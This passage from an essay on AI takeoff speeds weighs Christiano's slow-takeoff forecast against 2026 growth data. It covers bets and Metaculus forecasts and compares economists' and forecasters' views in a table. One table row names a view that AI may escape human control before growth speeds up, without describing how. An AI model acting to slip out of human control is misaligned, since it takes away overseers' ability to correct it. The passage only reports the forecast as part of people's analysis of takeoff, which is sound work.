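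In his 2018 essay, Christiano expected AI that could produce growth of perhaps 50% a year to arrive years before AI that could produce 100%, so the most powerful systems would emerge in a world that was already very strange. The world of 2026 is not strange in that way. If takeoff has begun, or will within a year or two, it looks like the kind he would call fast, but if it is further off, his forecast remains untested.

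I find the "untested" position more convincing for output than for AI's abilities.

 

In 2021 Christiano did not expect automated machine-learning researchers until around the start of a four-year doubling of world output. He now describes AI research as increasingly automated, but the world economy is still growing by about 3% a year. AI generates a lot of revenue, but its abilities have clearly advanced further ahead of its economic effects than he expected.

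### Bets and forecasts on the benchmark

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has offered to bet against Christiano's forecast at odds of 2:1, if someone can write good terms. If he meant staking $2 to win $1, he would need at least a 67% chance of being right to break even. He argued that developers are scaling AI up much faster than it is producing economic value, and he expected the gap to widen once AI automates AI research. He would be surprised, though not very, if the world economy doubled even once before growth became much faster. He also saw that the winner might not survive to collect, the problem that had stopped Yudkowsky and Christiano from betting.

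The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. The bet can be settled because it has a deadline and doesn't depend on a catastrophe, but it tests whether takeoff comes soon more than whether it is slow. Four years of 15% growth multiply output by about 1.75, so if the rest of the world grew no faster, a win for them would rule out a four-year doubling of world output before 2034. It would leave open a slow takeoff, a fast one or none at all after that.

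The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on the benchmark itself, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018). In April 2025, the site's users gave a 57% chance that a four-year doubling would come first. On a companion question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), they gave a 61% chance that the eight-year doubling would come first.

Neither figure means that most users expect a takeoff soon, because they gave only a 43% chance to any four-year doubling of world output before 2050 (WilliamKiely, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, 2020). A one-year doubling would almost certainly satisfy that question too, so the 43% covers both kinds of takeoff. If the 57% chance of a slow takeoff applies whenever a doubling happens, the forecasts together imply about a 25% chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, an 18%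 chance of a fast one and a 57% chance of neither. Users also expected the first year of 30% world growth around 2055 (Metaculus, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, 2020).

These forecasts are weak evidence of opinion in late 2026, because they date from 2025, before this year's jump in revenue and the shift in timelines. The benchmark question gained only one new forecaster between April and October 2025, so its probability may already have been out of date by then.

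### What each view expected by 2026

Among the main views, only versions of slow takeoff that finish before 2030 predicted rapid world growth in 2026. The table compares what each view implied with what happened.

| View | What it implied for late 2026 | How well the record fits |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff in the 2030s or later | Ordinary growth, with AI revenue and investment rising quickly | Well |
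| Slow takeoff completed before 2030 | Growth already rising, or about to rise very sharply | Badly |
| Yudkowsky: growth near trend until the end | Ordinary growth, with regulation keeping AI revenue and investment well below trillions | Well on growth and revenue, less well on investment |
| Kokotajlo: loss of control before growth speeds up | Ordinary growth while AI becomes profitable and more dangerous | Well |
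| Economists: modest effects for decades | At most a few tenths of a point of extra growth | Well |

World growth barely distinguishes between the views that fit it. Suppose growth of about 3% in 2026 had a 99% chance under one view and a 95% chance under another. Observing it would favour the first by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1. If it had only a 20% chance under the view that a slow takeoff would occur before 2030, the same observation would favour either of the other two views over that one by about five to one.

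AI revenue and investment separate the views a little more. They slightly favour Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's, but are little evidence for or against Kokotajlo's, since he always expected profitable AI. Few of the economists' forecasts included AI revenue, so a rapid rise doesn't directly contradict most of them.

Better evidence might come from the physical economy. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) suggests measuring takeoff by how many years of ordinary progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would fit into one calendar year after AI automates scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view, physical technology changes little while AI improves itself for some months, and then centuries of progress follow within months or even days. On the slow view, AI must also automate factories and chip production before each advance can speed up the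 next, so physical changes appear before AI can replace scientists completely. If AI could do all scientific thinking by 2028 and factories still looked much as they do now, that would be strong evidence against slow takeoff, and people could observe it before output doubled in a single year.

### Whether AI is an ordinary technology

Sceptics argue that if hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and years of widespread use have raised output by perhaps 1%, AI may be the latest in a series of useful inventions. Cotra thinks many people who worry little about extinction hold a similar view. They expect AI that deserves to be called human-level quite soon, but think it will only keep growth in the richest countries at about 2% a year, or add half a percentage point to it.

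Economists seem to agree even when they assume very capable AI. Karger and colleagues surveyed them and asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI outperforms the best people in research, programming and leadership and can do nearly all physical tasks. Schubert reports that they still expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, compared with 61% today. He suspects that many of them had not fully absorbed the scenario. If machines can do almost everything, it certainly needs explaining why most people who work today would still have jobs, though regulation and a preference for human company could be part of the reason.

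Schubert's main reply to sceptics is that customers keep paying more for AI. Investors can be carried away by hype, but people who use a product every day are less likely to be badly wrong about its value. He thinks those who expect AI to take many decades to transform the economy now have to explain why revenue growth would slow dramatically.

Yarrow Bouchard, responding to the post, objects that a trend is not an explanation. Software companies and Tesla also grew very quickly for a few years, and nobody concluded that they would take over the world economy. Revenue could rise because AI is approaching human ability at everything, because a few narrow uses are very profitable, or because of a bubble. To choose between these explanations, we need to know what the technology will be able to do, which is what we were trying to infer from the revenue. The objection is right about long extrapolations,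 but it is weaker support for the claim that AI is ordinary, because the two leading AI companies earn more than five times as much as they did a year ago and the technology's limits are not yet clear.

The other reply is that new technologies take time to affect output. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but they expect it to affect growth with "long and variable lags". They argue that growth can reach double digits soon only if several conditions are all met. AI must quickly automate work throughout the economy and greatly accelerate research. People must keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, and somebody must be able to buy the extra output. Firms must invest to produce that output, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain. Moll and Imas recommend thinking first about how rich people will be, rather than about a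 growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years, for example, takes growth of only 4.7% a year.

Long delays in adoption explain how AI could be extraordinary without having changed the growth figures. But they also weaken the case for slow takeoff, because much stronger AI may replace weaker systems before businesses have put them to use. Davidson's best guess in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* was that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI that can do all cognitive work, unless people chose to go slower.
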